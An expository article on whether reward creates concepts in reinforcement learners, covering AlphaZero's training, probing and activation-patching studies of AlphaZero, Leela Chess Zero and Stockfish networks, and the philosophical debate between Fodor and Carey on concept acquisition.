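# Reward-driven concept learning in AlphaZero and other reinforcement learners

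## What it means for reward to create a concept

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A learning algorithm then changes the agent's parameters so that later actions earn more reward. Nobody tells the agent which features of its situation matter. The best-known example is probably AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, and lost none.

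Stockfish at that time judged positions by features that people had written into it by hand, such as the value of the pieces, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. AlphaZero got the rules, the placement of the pieces and the result of each finished game, but none of these features. Researchers who later examined its neural network could read many of Stockfish's features from it, so training only for good results had apparently produced knowledge of king safety.

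*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a function that assigns a number to each network input. A simple example returns 1 when the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Whether White can take Black's queen is harder to compute, because it depends on lines of attack and the pieces that block them. A trained system may compute such functions internally and use them to choose actions. The concepts it both represents and uses make up its learned ontology.

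The AlphaZero result might generalize to all goals or only to some. The strong claim is that optimization pressure, the repeated adjustment of parameters toward higher reward, makes a system form the concepts its goal requires, whatever the goal. The restricted claim is that this happens only where the goal gives learnable feedback, meaning that a partly right concept scores better than none, so the feedback can guide small parameter changes.

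Both claims predict that AlphaZero will come to represent king safety, so success at chess cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ for goals that require a concept that is useless when only half learned. On the strong claim, a learner that fails at such a goal has had too little training or too small a network, and more training or a larger network should eventually produce the concept. On the restricted claim, the failure will persist as training increases, and the solution is to keep the goal but change the feedback, for instance by rewarding intermediate steps. Because a defender of the strong claim can always attribute failure to too little training, a fair test has to compare the failed learner's training with the amount that was ample for tasks of similar size.

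*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest published statement of the strong claim. It hypothesizes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize an agent's reward in its environment. For example, a squirrel can minimize its hunger only if it can recognize good nuts, remember where it cached them and keep rivals from stealing them. Another of the paper's main examples is AlphaZero, which learned about openings, endgames, piece mobility and king safety from a reward that was 0 until the last step of the game.

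This argument shows only that if a goal requires a concept, an agent that achieves the goal has that concept or something equivalent. That is close to a tautology, and it leaves open whether training will ever produce such an agent. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent that can continually adjust its behavior to improve its reward must end up with whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands. Their conjecture assumes that some improvement is always within reach, which the restricted claim does not assume. Silver and colleagues also concede that they cannot guarantee how much experience learning takes, that one can construct environments in which learning fails, and that learning from very long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. Their position is therefore weaker than the strong claim. Their critics mostly raise other objections. *Scalar reward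 is not enough* (2021) objects to combining several objectives into one number, but accepts the hypothesis for knowledge and learning.

### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The vector p contains a probability p_a for every move a, and the number v estimates the final result from that position. The policy network produces p and the value network produces v, and the two share most of their layers. θ stands for all the parameters, which start at random values and which training adjusts in a repeated loop.

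1. The current network plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead through possible continuations. One search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and descends the tree of moves, preferring moves with few visits so far, a high probability under p and a high average v in the positions they led to.
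2. The visit counts at the current position yield π, a probability distribution over the available moves. The program draws its move from π and stores π alongside the position as the search target.
3. When the game ends, the rules settle the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Games that exceed a maximum length count as draws, so every game yields a result.
4. Gradient descent changes θ in small steps that lower the loss on stored positions. Further games use the updated network.

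The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The middle term, −πᵀ log p, is the negative of the sum of π_a log p_a over all moves, and it is smallest when p equals π. Suppose 600 of the 800 simulations go to one move and 200 to another, so that π = (0.75, 0.25). A policy that gives the two moves equal probability scores 0.69 on this term, and a policy that matches π scores 0.56, the lowest possible value. The last term, c‖θ‖², is a regularization term that penalizes large parameters, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 such steps on batches of 4,096 positions, with 44 million games of self-play, in nine hours on several thousand specialized chips.

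The policy network thus trains on the output of a search that the same network guided, but the search also adds information from the rules of the game. It can determine which positions follow from a sequence of moves and score exactly any simulated line that ends the game. If a network with random parameters guides a search from a position where checkmate is one move away, some of the 800 simulations will probably find the mate. Its value of +1 will draw further simulations to the same move, and π will favor it. Training moves p toward π, while the games that end in mate train the value network to rate such positions as good. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then use the better estimate without reaching the mate itself. In this way, knowledge of the result can spread backward through the game a few moves at a time.

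### Delayed, rare, dense and learnable

A game of 80 moves, counting each player's moves separately, ends in one of three results, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The value network trains on that same result at every position it sees from the game. The policy network gets more information, because it trains on the distribution over moves that each search produces. The game contains 80 searches, 64,000 simulations in all, so it can supply up to 80 search targets for one result. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program sampled at most 30 positions per game on average, because neighboring positions are so similar that using all of them risks overfitting, but that still leaves tens of different targets per game.

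Chess therefore combines delayed reward with dense feedback. A delayed reward comes in every episode, but only at the end. Feedback is dense when a training signal arrives at most steps, whether from the reward itself or from intermediate targets like π. The common description of AlphaZero as having learned from wins and losses alone is right about its reward but omits most of its training signal.

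Rare reward is a different and harder condition, in which an agent almost never receives any reward until it is already competent. An example is a video game where the first points come only after a long series of correct actions. A beginner who plays chess at random still gets a result from every game and sometimes wins, but a beginner at this video game may play a million episodes that all earn zero reward.

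Whether a learner can follow a signal depends not only on the signal's timing and density but also on whether partly correct features reduce the learner's error. Suppose there are no draws, and wins and losses are equally common. An untrained value network that predicts v = 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of 1. If some feature of the position, such as a rough estimate of who has more material, predicts the winner 60 percent of the time, the best prediction from it is v = +0.2 for the favored side and −0.2 for the other, which lowers the error to 0.96. A cruder version that is right only 55 percent of the time still lowers the error to 0.99. Because each improvement in the feature reduces the error a little, gradient descent has a slope to follow from the crude version to the good one. Parity, whether a count is odd or even, has no such slope, because knowing all but one of the items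 still leaves both answers equally likely.

Dense feedback can also fail this test. A search target gets its information from the value network that guided the search and from any finished games that the simulations reached. If the value network has learned nothing and the end of the game is far away, the program still stores a target for every move, but the targets don't systematically favor good moves over bad ones.

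### Three senses of having a concept

Asking whether reward created a concept requires knowing what it means for a network to have that concept. The earlier example of whether White can capture Black's queen applies here too.

The concept is expressible if some setting of the parameters would make the network compute it. This depends only on the architecture, so training doesn't change it. The concept is readable if a probe, a simple model trained for the purpose, can recover the answer from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing a position. The concept is used if the network's choices depend on it, so that changing the internal answer from yes to no would change the moves it prefers. A concept can be readable even if the network hasn't computed it or doesn't use it. For example, the number of pieces on the board can be read directly from the input, and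 a network could accurately record a feature that none of its moves depends on.

Most of the evidence about learned concepts comes from probes. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes. They ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded a layer's 16,384 activations for each position as a vector h. A chess program supplied the concept's true value for each position. They fitted weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b approximated that value; for yes-or-no concepts, they passed the sum through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. A penalty on the size of the weights drove most of them to zero. They tested the probe on positions they had not used to fit it. Their score for numerical concepts is r², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing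 the average.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept directly from the position of the pieces. Even a linear probe can fit a lot when it has thousands of inputs, so controls are needed. McGrath and colleagues ran the same regression on the raw board input to measure what the network's computation had added. They also replaced the concept with random numbers to test whether the probe could fit arbitrary targets.

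Hewitt and Liang developed a random control for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives the inputs random labels, which the probe can only memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In one bracket-matching task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes with shuffled labels stayed at the baseline of about 24 percent, while probes with real labels reached 100 percent. Hewitt and Liang also found that, for part-of-speech labeling, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

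However, selectivity reflects the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. If only the probe memorized the task, the swap should not have changed accuracy.

Every activation in a network is a function of the input. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The board already determines whether White can take the queen, but a network can put that information into a more convenient form. McGrath and colleagues compare an image with an encrypted copy of it, which contains the same information but is useless to a viewer without the key. A linear probe on the raw board can only add up contributions from separate squares, whereas whether a rook attacks a queen depends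 jointly on the rook, the queen and every square between them. If several layers have computed the answer and left it in a few activations, a weighted sum is enough to recover it. A successful probe therefore shows that the network has computed something that the probe could not compute from the raw board.

A probe's accuracy does not show which concept the network has. The activations might track a proxy, a simpler feature that yields the same reward in training as the intended concept and agrees with it on nearly every position tested. Held-out positions guard against accidental agreement, but not against a proxy that is just as reliable on new positions from the same source. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no value of r² between 0 and 1 marks the point where a concept becomes present.

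Probes can also miss concepts that a network represents. Suppose a layer represents a threatened queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. A probe limited to a few nonzero weights will have them on the squares that queens most often occupy, so it will miss threats to queens on other squares.

Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention. Changing the board is awkward because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen is pinned against its own king, for example, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so researchers can't change one fact without changing the other. They can instead change the activations that seem to carry the concept and see how the network's moves change. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states it never enters in play, where its later computation makes no sense. Negative results are also hard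 to interpret. *Refit the Probe* has the subtitle "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test" because, if researchers delete one direction in the space of activations and the behavior survives, the network may have the same information along another direction.

### Fodor's objection and Carey's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that nobody learns a concept, in the sense of acquiring one that was previously unavailable to them. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record Fodor's summary of the argument. Learning a concept would have to mean forming and confirming hypotheses. But a learner needs concepts to state the hypotheses, so the basic ones cannot be learned, and Fodor held that most concepts are basic. A later version of the argument drops the premise that most concepts are basic. To test whether "bachelor" means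 "unmarried man", a learner must think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. Fodor did not conclude that all concepts are innate, since some may be acquired by a process other than learning, such as the imprinting of young animals.

Fodor's argument applies to neural networks with little change. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reject his conclusion but spell out the parallel: the architecture fixes the space of possible parameter settings in advance, each setting amounts to a hypothesis, and training only shifts weight among options that were there from the start. On this view, AlphaZero selected king safety from the options its architecture already allowed, rather than acquiring it as a new concept.

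The psychologist Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that not all learning is hypothesis testing and that a new concept need not be a logical construction out of old ones. One of her examples is the indigo bunting, which migrates by the stars. A nestling learns which part of the sky is north by registering the point around which the stars turn. When researchers made a planetarium sky rotate about an arbitrary point, the birds later steered by that point instead. The bunting never weighs one candidate pattern of stars against another, even though a scientist could list the patterns it is able to learn. Carey thinks people can acquire some concepts in a similarly direct way. Someone who meets a kangaroo for the first time can set up a new concept for animals of that kind without defining it in older terms. Concepts such as the integers are harder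 to learn and require what Carey calls Quinean bootstrapping, in which the learner must also build the concept's role in thought.

Carey's reply also depends on a distinction she takes from her critic Georges Rey. A learner possesses a concept if they could eventually develop the ability to use it, and the concept is manifest if they can use it now for inference and action. She calls possession unproblematic but empty, since everyone agrees that any concept people end up with is one they could end up with. The substantive question is how concepts become manifest.

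Gradient descent looks more like the bunting than like Fodor's hypothesis tester. At any moment the network has one setting of its parameters, and training adjusts that setting slightly to reduce the error on a batch of positions. The network doesn't store the other possible settings. Even if each setting is called a hypothesis, as in Rule and Piantadosi's parallel, the circularity is avoidable. Michael Deigan argues in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) that a learner who samples hypotheses at random can hit on one by luck, without having been able to form it beforehand.

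Fodor is right about possession in Rey's sense, which corresponds to what a network can express. His argument fits chess better than it fits child development. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, points out that a vocabulary of perceptual features cannot express "cause" or "seven". Every chess concept, however, is by definition a function of the board. If the architecture can compute that function, it could do so before the first game, so reward cannot make the concept new in this sense.

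A concept can count as new if a probe can read it from the trained network but not from the raw input or from the same network before training. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a small example at the symposium that Niyogi and Snedeker transcribed. Their network learned the properties of four families of eight items each. The families shared no inputs or outputs, and nothing in the input marked roles in different families as alike, but the hidden layer came to group items by their role within their family.

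A concept can also be new in the sense that the network's choices begin to depend on it. The strong and restricted claims need this sense most, because reward can shape what a network represents only through what the network uses. Each step of gradient descent responds to errors in p and v, so a concept that affects neither output can arise as a by-product of the architecture or of other learning, but not because of reward.

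## Known chess concepts in AlphaZero

If reward created a concept such as king safety in AlphaZero, a probe should detect it in the trained network but not in the same network before training. McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this for many chess concepts in a 2021 preprint, published in a journal in 2022. Their probes recovered many of the concepts, but detecting a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Most of the evidence about use comes from later experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero.

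### Probing a million steps of training

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from random parameters for a million steps, slightly longer than the original run, and examined the network at many points during training. The network has 20 blocks. Each block computes an adjustment to its input activations and adds it to them, so a result from an early block can pass unchanged through the later ones. The policy and value outputs both depend on the activations after block 20.

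Some of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. They include material, mobility, king safety, threats, space (control of safe squares in the center) and imbalance (bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops). McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more. These include whether the player to move is in check, whether one of that player's pawns is pinned to the king, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move.

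The test positions came from 100,000 human games, none of which AlphaZero had seen. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and saved network. The resulting grid shows when in training and where in the network each concept becomes readable.

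The grid includes the control on the raw board, as block 0, and another at step 0, when the network's parameters are still random. Even a random network spreads the board over thousands of activations, which could by itself make a concept easier for a linear probe to fit. Both controls scored low for many concepts. The probes for random labels scored zero throughout.

### The order in which concepts appear

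For many concepts, the probes recovered little at any depth until about step 32,000, which was 3 percent of the way through training. By then, the network had trained on about 131 million positions from more than four million games. In later checkpoints, accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten blocks and then stayed level in deeper blocks. McGrath and colleagues reported in the preprint that the probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 in the fully trained network.

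A second analysis asked how the concepts relate to the value network's estimate v. McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

to v, where c lists the values of several concepts in a position, w and b are fitted numbers, and tanh squeezes the result between −1 and 1. Unlike a probe, this formula takes no activations as input. It predicts the network's output from concepts that a chess program has computed, and each weight in w measures how strongly v varies with one concept when the others stay fixed.

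In the simplest version, c contained only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. By about step 128,000, these ratios had settled near the values beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

Another version used six of Stockfish's terms. Material and space were the first to receive weights significantly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights stayed small until about step 32,000, when probes also began to detect them in the activations. The preprint dates the influence of material to about step 16,000, which is compatible with the journal version, where most of the learning about material happens between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

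These dates don't depend on a single training run. The weights are averages over three runs that started from different random parameters, and McGrath and colleagues also repeated the full grid of probes on a second run.

Kramnik's assessment gives a similar order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between networks from different stages of one training run. Each pair of networks played 100 games.

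- The network from step 32,000 won every game against the one from step 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier network had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges.
- The network from step 64,000 won 79 games against the one from step 32,000 and lost one. Kramnik saw the main difference in king safety. The earlier network underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.
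- The network from step 128,000 beat the one from step 64,000 by 52 wins to 8. It could judge more accurately which attacks would succeed, and sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended and won with the extra material.

This is one expert's reading of games from one run, and Kramnik also found the network from step 64,000 somewhat stronger in every respect. But his account suggests why king safety came after material. When both players regularly lose pieces by accident, material decides most games, so a rough idea of king safety would hardly lower the value network's error. Once both players keep their pieces, the same idea predicts more results. Self-play may therefore have taught the network about material first, which then made king safety learnable from game results. The restricted claim predicts this order, but the strong claim is also compatible with it.

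AlphaZero's opening moves changed at about the same time. The untrained policy network gave White's 20 possible first moves nearly equal probability, or 4.32 bits of uncertainty. After a million training steps, the uncertainty had fallen to 2.86 bits, about the same as a choice among seven equally likely moves. In human games, it rose from 0.33 bits in those recorded between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

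Most standard openings appeared between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, as the total probability the network assigned to four common replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 percent. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognize good openings only after it had learned about material and mobility. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it would also be consistent with a better value network having caused both the learning of those concepts and the shift in openings.

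AlphaZero's openings also show that the goal of winning did not fully determine what it learned. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies on the third move that many experts consider equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero put about 90 percent of the probability on one reply. In the other two, it put 86 and 89 percent on the alternative. Training to win does not require preferring one of two equally good moves, so chance early in training could determine which one AlphaZero favored.

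### What the probes missed

Some pawn concepts stayed near zero in the preprint's results. The match between the network's activations and Stockfish's threats term rose during training and later fell. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later blocks. Imbalance was readable in early blocks but not in the last one. Its weight in the formula for v rose briefly around step 32,000, then returned to nearly zero.

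A simple explanation for the imbalance result is that the early blocks computed something related to imbalance, but it was of little use to the value network, so later blocks did not preserve it. The fading of threats and material is harder to explain, because a strong player needs both. The network may have replaced Stockfish's versions of these concepts with better ones, or combined them with other information in a form that a linear probe cannot separate.

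McGrath and colleagues also searched for concepts without naming them in advance. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks the activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) later looked for chess concepts that human players lack.

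McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that this happened because the two programs search differently. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange is over, so its evaluation can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's simulations may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. If this is right, the probe disagreed with Stockfish because AlphaZero had learned a different concept, the one its own search required.

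The probe for threatened checkmate also suggests that the network represents some consequences of moves not yet made. The concept is about the opponent's next move, and the probe's accuracy kept rising through all the blocks without leveling off.

The limits that McGrath and colleagues describe apply to both the successes and the failures. Correlated features can mislead a probe. For example, positions with an exposed king often share other features, such as queens still on the board, and a probe can rely on those instead. The limit on a probe's nonzero weights can hide threats to a queen on an unusual square. It might also explain some of the missing pawn concepts, since a weak pawn can stand almost anywhere.

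McGrath and colleagues' method also measures only correlation. They avoided causal methods because those would have required them to assume a causal structure that might misrepresent the network. The formula for v also shows only correlation, even though it concerns the network's output. The side with more material usually wins, so any accurate estimate of the result will correlate with material, however the network arrives at it.

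### Intervening on look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on Leela's activations to test whether the network uses a concept. They studied the policy network without tree search. It still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

The concept tested was the best move two turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately. This move counts as a concept because the current board determines it, but computing it requires working out how the game should continue. A network could play many good moves without computing it, for instance by recognizing patterns that usually favor an attack.

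The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues examined learned to match the recorded searches of an earlier Leela network. Reward influenced it only indirectly, through the results of its predecessors' games, which had shaped their searches. They consider this training objective similar to AlphaZero's.

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has a vector of activations for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each word or part of a word. Components called attention heads move information between squares, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determines how much information flows from any square to any other. Because each vector belongs to a particular square, researchers can investigate which squares' activations store information about a future move.

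Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn must capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

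To test this, they used activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's activations on the changed board. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's, to target sophisticated computation rather than simple patterns.

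Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effects of patching 61 other squares, leaving out the square of the first move and the one where they had changed the board. The most influential of the 61 in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

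They then found that a head in layer 12 often transfers this information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the one entry in the head's table for this transfer to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. Knight heads, for example, connect squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked the information those heads carry away from that move's landing square. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect, so the intervention probably did not just damage the network in general.

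Finally, a probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a randomly initialized network. So in these positions, a probe can read the best future move from the network, and the network uses it.

It is less clear how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues' selection of puzzles favored hard tactical positions that the network could solve, many of them involving sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, and the results were weaker in the other 17 percent. They also tested only one line of play at a time. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information about positions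 up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly between positions.

### Solutions that later layers override

A network can represent the right continuation and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the same Leela network seemed to solve partway through its computation and then got wrong. They took the activations after each of the 15 layers and passed them directly through the network's output stage. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would have chosen if its computation had stopped at that layer.

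The correct move often ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues used selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate. Most solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures anything nor gives check.

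Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions, those on the landing square of the third move again had an outsized effect on the probability of the correct move, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the chosen move.

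To find out what had displaced the solution, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer's choice of moves favored. They used Stockfish 8 to calculate how much every legal move would change a concept c, such as king safety, and averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m after layer ℓ, s is the current position, and s′ is the position after the move. A move that makes the player's own king safer therefore counts toward king safety in proportion to its probability. The early and middle layers gave more probability to moves that attack the enemy king or create threats. The late layers shifted probability toward moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

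Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations to counteract this shift. For each concept, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for it, then pushed the activations in that direction or the opposite one. Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, just before the last layer, had the largest effect, raising the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. At the strength that worked best, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7 percent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Pushing the activations in random directions had much smaller effects.

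This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves overrides the solution, but weaker evidence that the network contains a concept matching Stockfish's threats or king safety. Sandmann and colleagues derived the direction from the network's output, by finding which changes would make it choose safer moves. Success therefore shows that the activations control how safe the moves are, but not that they encode safety in Stockfish's terms. Sandmann and colleagues treat those terms only as proxies.

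Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search with its original training settings on the forgotten puzzles, and it put 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, on average. The policy network learns to copy the search, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution rather than the quiet moves. This suggests that the override came not from a fault in the training objective but from a lack of training on positions like these, which had probably never come up.

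The last layer generally makes the network much stronger. In a tournament between the policies of different layers, the complete network was rated 2,268 and the policy of the layer before it was rated 1,670. Safe play evidently wins in most positions that self-play produces, but the parameters that favor it also affect the rare positions in which a sacrifice wins. The forgotten puzzles are therefore evidence against a simple reading of the strong claim, which is that a network's moves will follow any learned concept that the goal requires. Training adjusts how much a concept influences moves in the positions that occur in training, and in other positions a habit that usually earns the same reward can take precedence. More training on positions in which a sacrifice wins might well correct this, since the feedback favors the right move. Leela's errors in parity-like positions may be harder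 to correct, because a partly right answer there may earn no reward.

### Networks that learn from engine evaluations

Chess concepts also appear in networks that were never trained by reward. Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network trained mainly to reproduce the scores that chess engines assign to positions. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed this network in Stockfish 14.1, using the terms of the old evaluation as concepts.

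All the concepts were easier to read from the first layer's output than from the input. The gain was largest for "winnable", a term that reflects whether an advantage is likely to be enough to win, where the probe's score rose more than fourfold. There was almost no gain for space, which contributes little to the network's evaluation.

King safety was an exception. The hand-written king-safety term matched the network's activations poorly and explained little of its output, yet the network evaluated attacks on the king better than the old evaluation did. When Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two disagreed about who was winning, the old evaluation often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety differently and more effectively. A low probe score can therefore mean that a network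 has a better version of the concept than the people who wrote the probe's labels. This may also be true of the concepts that faded in AlphaZero.

Stockfish's network also detected forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and coming attacks on the king without searching, although it only evaluates positions and doesn't propose moves. A network can therefore learn the tactical knowledge that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero without being trained on reward or having a policy network. However, both AlphaZero and Stockfish's network were trained on feedback that is dense and learnable.

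AlphaZero is still better evidence than the early Stockfish networks that reward can lead to new concepts. Those networks learned from scores produced by engines into which people had written king safety, so some of that knowledge could have reached the networks through the scores. AlphaZero's training targets came only from its own play and the rules of chess.

A readable concept may also be narrower than its name suggests. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using a 270-million-parameter transformer that Anian Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's evaluations. The transformer plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is far weaker at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. The pieces move the same way and ideas such as controlling the center still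 apply, but memorized openings no longer help.

Lomasov and colleagues fitted probes for six concepts on standard positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labeled. The accuracy of their best method fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and from 77.2 to 72.9 percent for control of the center. Across concepts and probe types, the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points, although they describe the overall drop as 10 to 20 percent. They conclude that the network relies more on memorized patterns than on abstract concepts.

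The probes may account for part of the drop. A probe fitted to standard positions can rely on features that accompany a concept only in standard openings, and will then fail on Chess960 even if the network represents the concept equally well in both kinds of position. Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions also did poorly, but they had just 40 examples of each concept.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85 percent in the early layers to 50–65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human concepts as the network optimizes for strong moves. But the first layer they report, layer 2, is close to the input, so some of the early accuracy may come from information a probe could read from the board itself. Some concepts also faded in AlphaZero's later blocks, so the effect does not depend on whether a network learns from reward or from an engine's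 scores.

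## Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

All the named concepts that McGrath and colleagues probed for in AlphaZero came from people. A probe for king safety needs labels from someone who already has the concept, so the results depend partly on which concepts researchers chose to look for. Concepts that human players lack would be stronger evidence that reward creates concepts, because nobody could have chosen them in advance or taken them from human chess theory.

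A possible example from Go is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general concept may have motivated it, but nobody has yet identified one. One surprising move is weak evidence for a concept, because a deep search can find a good move by calculation alone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues searched more systematically for new concepts in chess, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

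### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector v with one entry for each activation in a layer. The dot product v·z gives a number for any position with activations z, as with a linear probe. But v can come from AlphaZero's search instead of human labels.

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of its policy network preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 61 percent of the points. The differences between them developed late in training, so they are more likely to be complex.

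For each position, tree search returns a chosen line of play and several inferior ones, which have lower value estimates or fewer visits. Write z_t⁺ for the activations at step t of the chosen line and z_t⁻ for those at step t of an inferior line. The method then solves this problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t up to T

T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimizing this sum drives most entries to zero. The inequalities as written allow v = 0, so a working version must also require a positive margin. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

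These inequalities fit a plan that increases something, such as piece activity. The researchers reverse them for a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece. They also leave out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero may have chosen between those arbitrarily.

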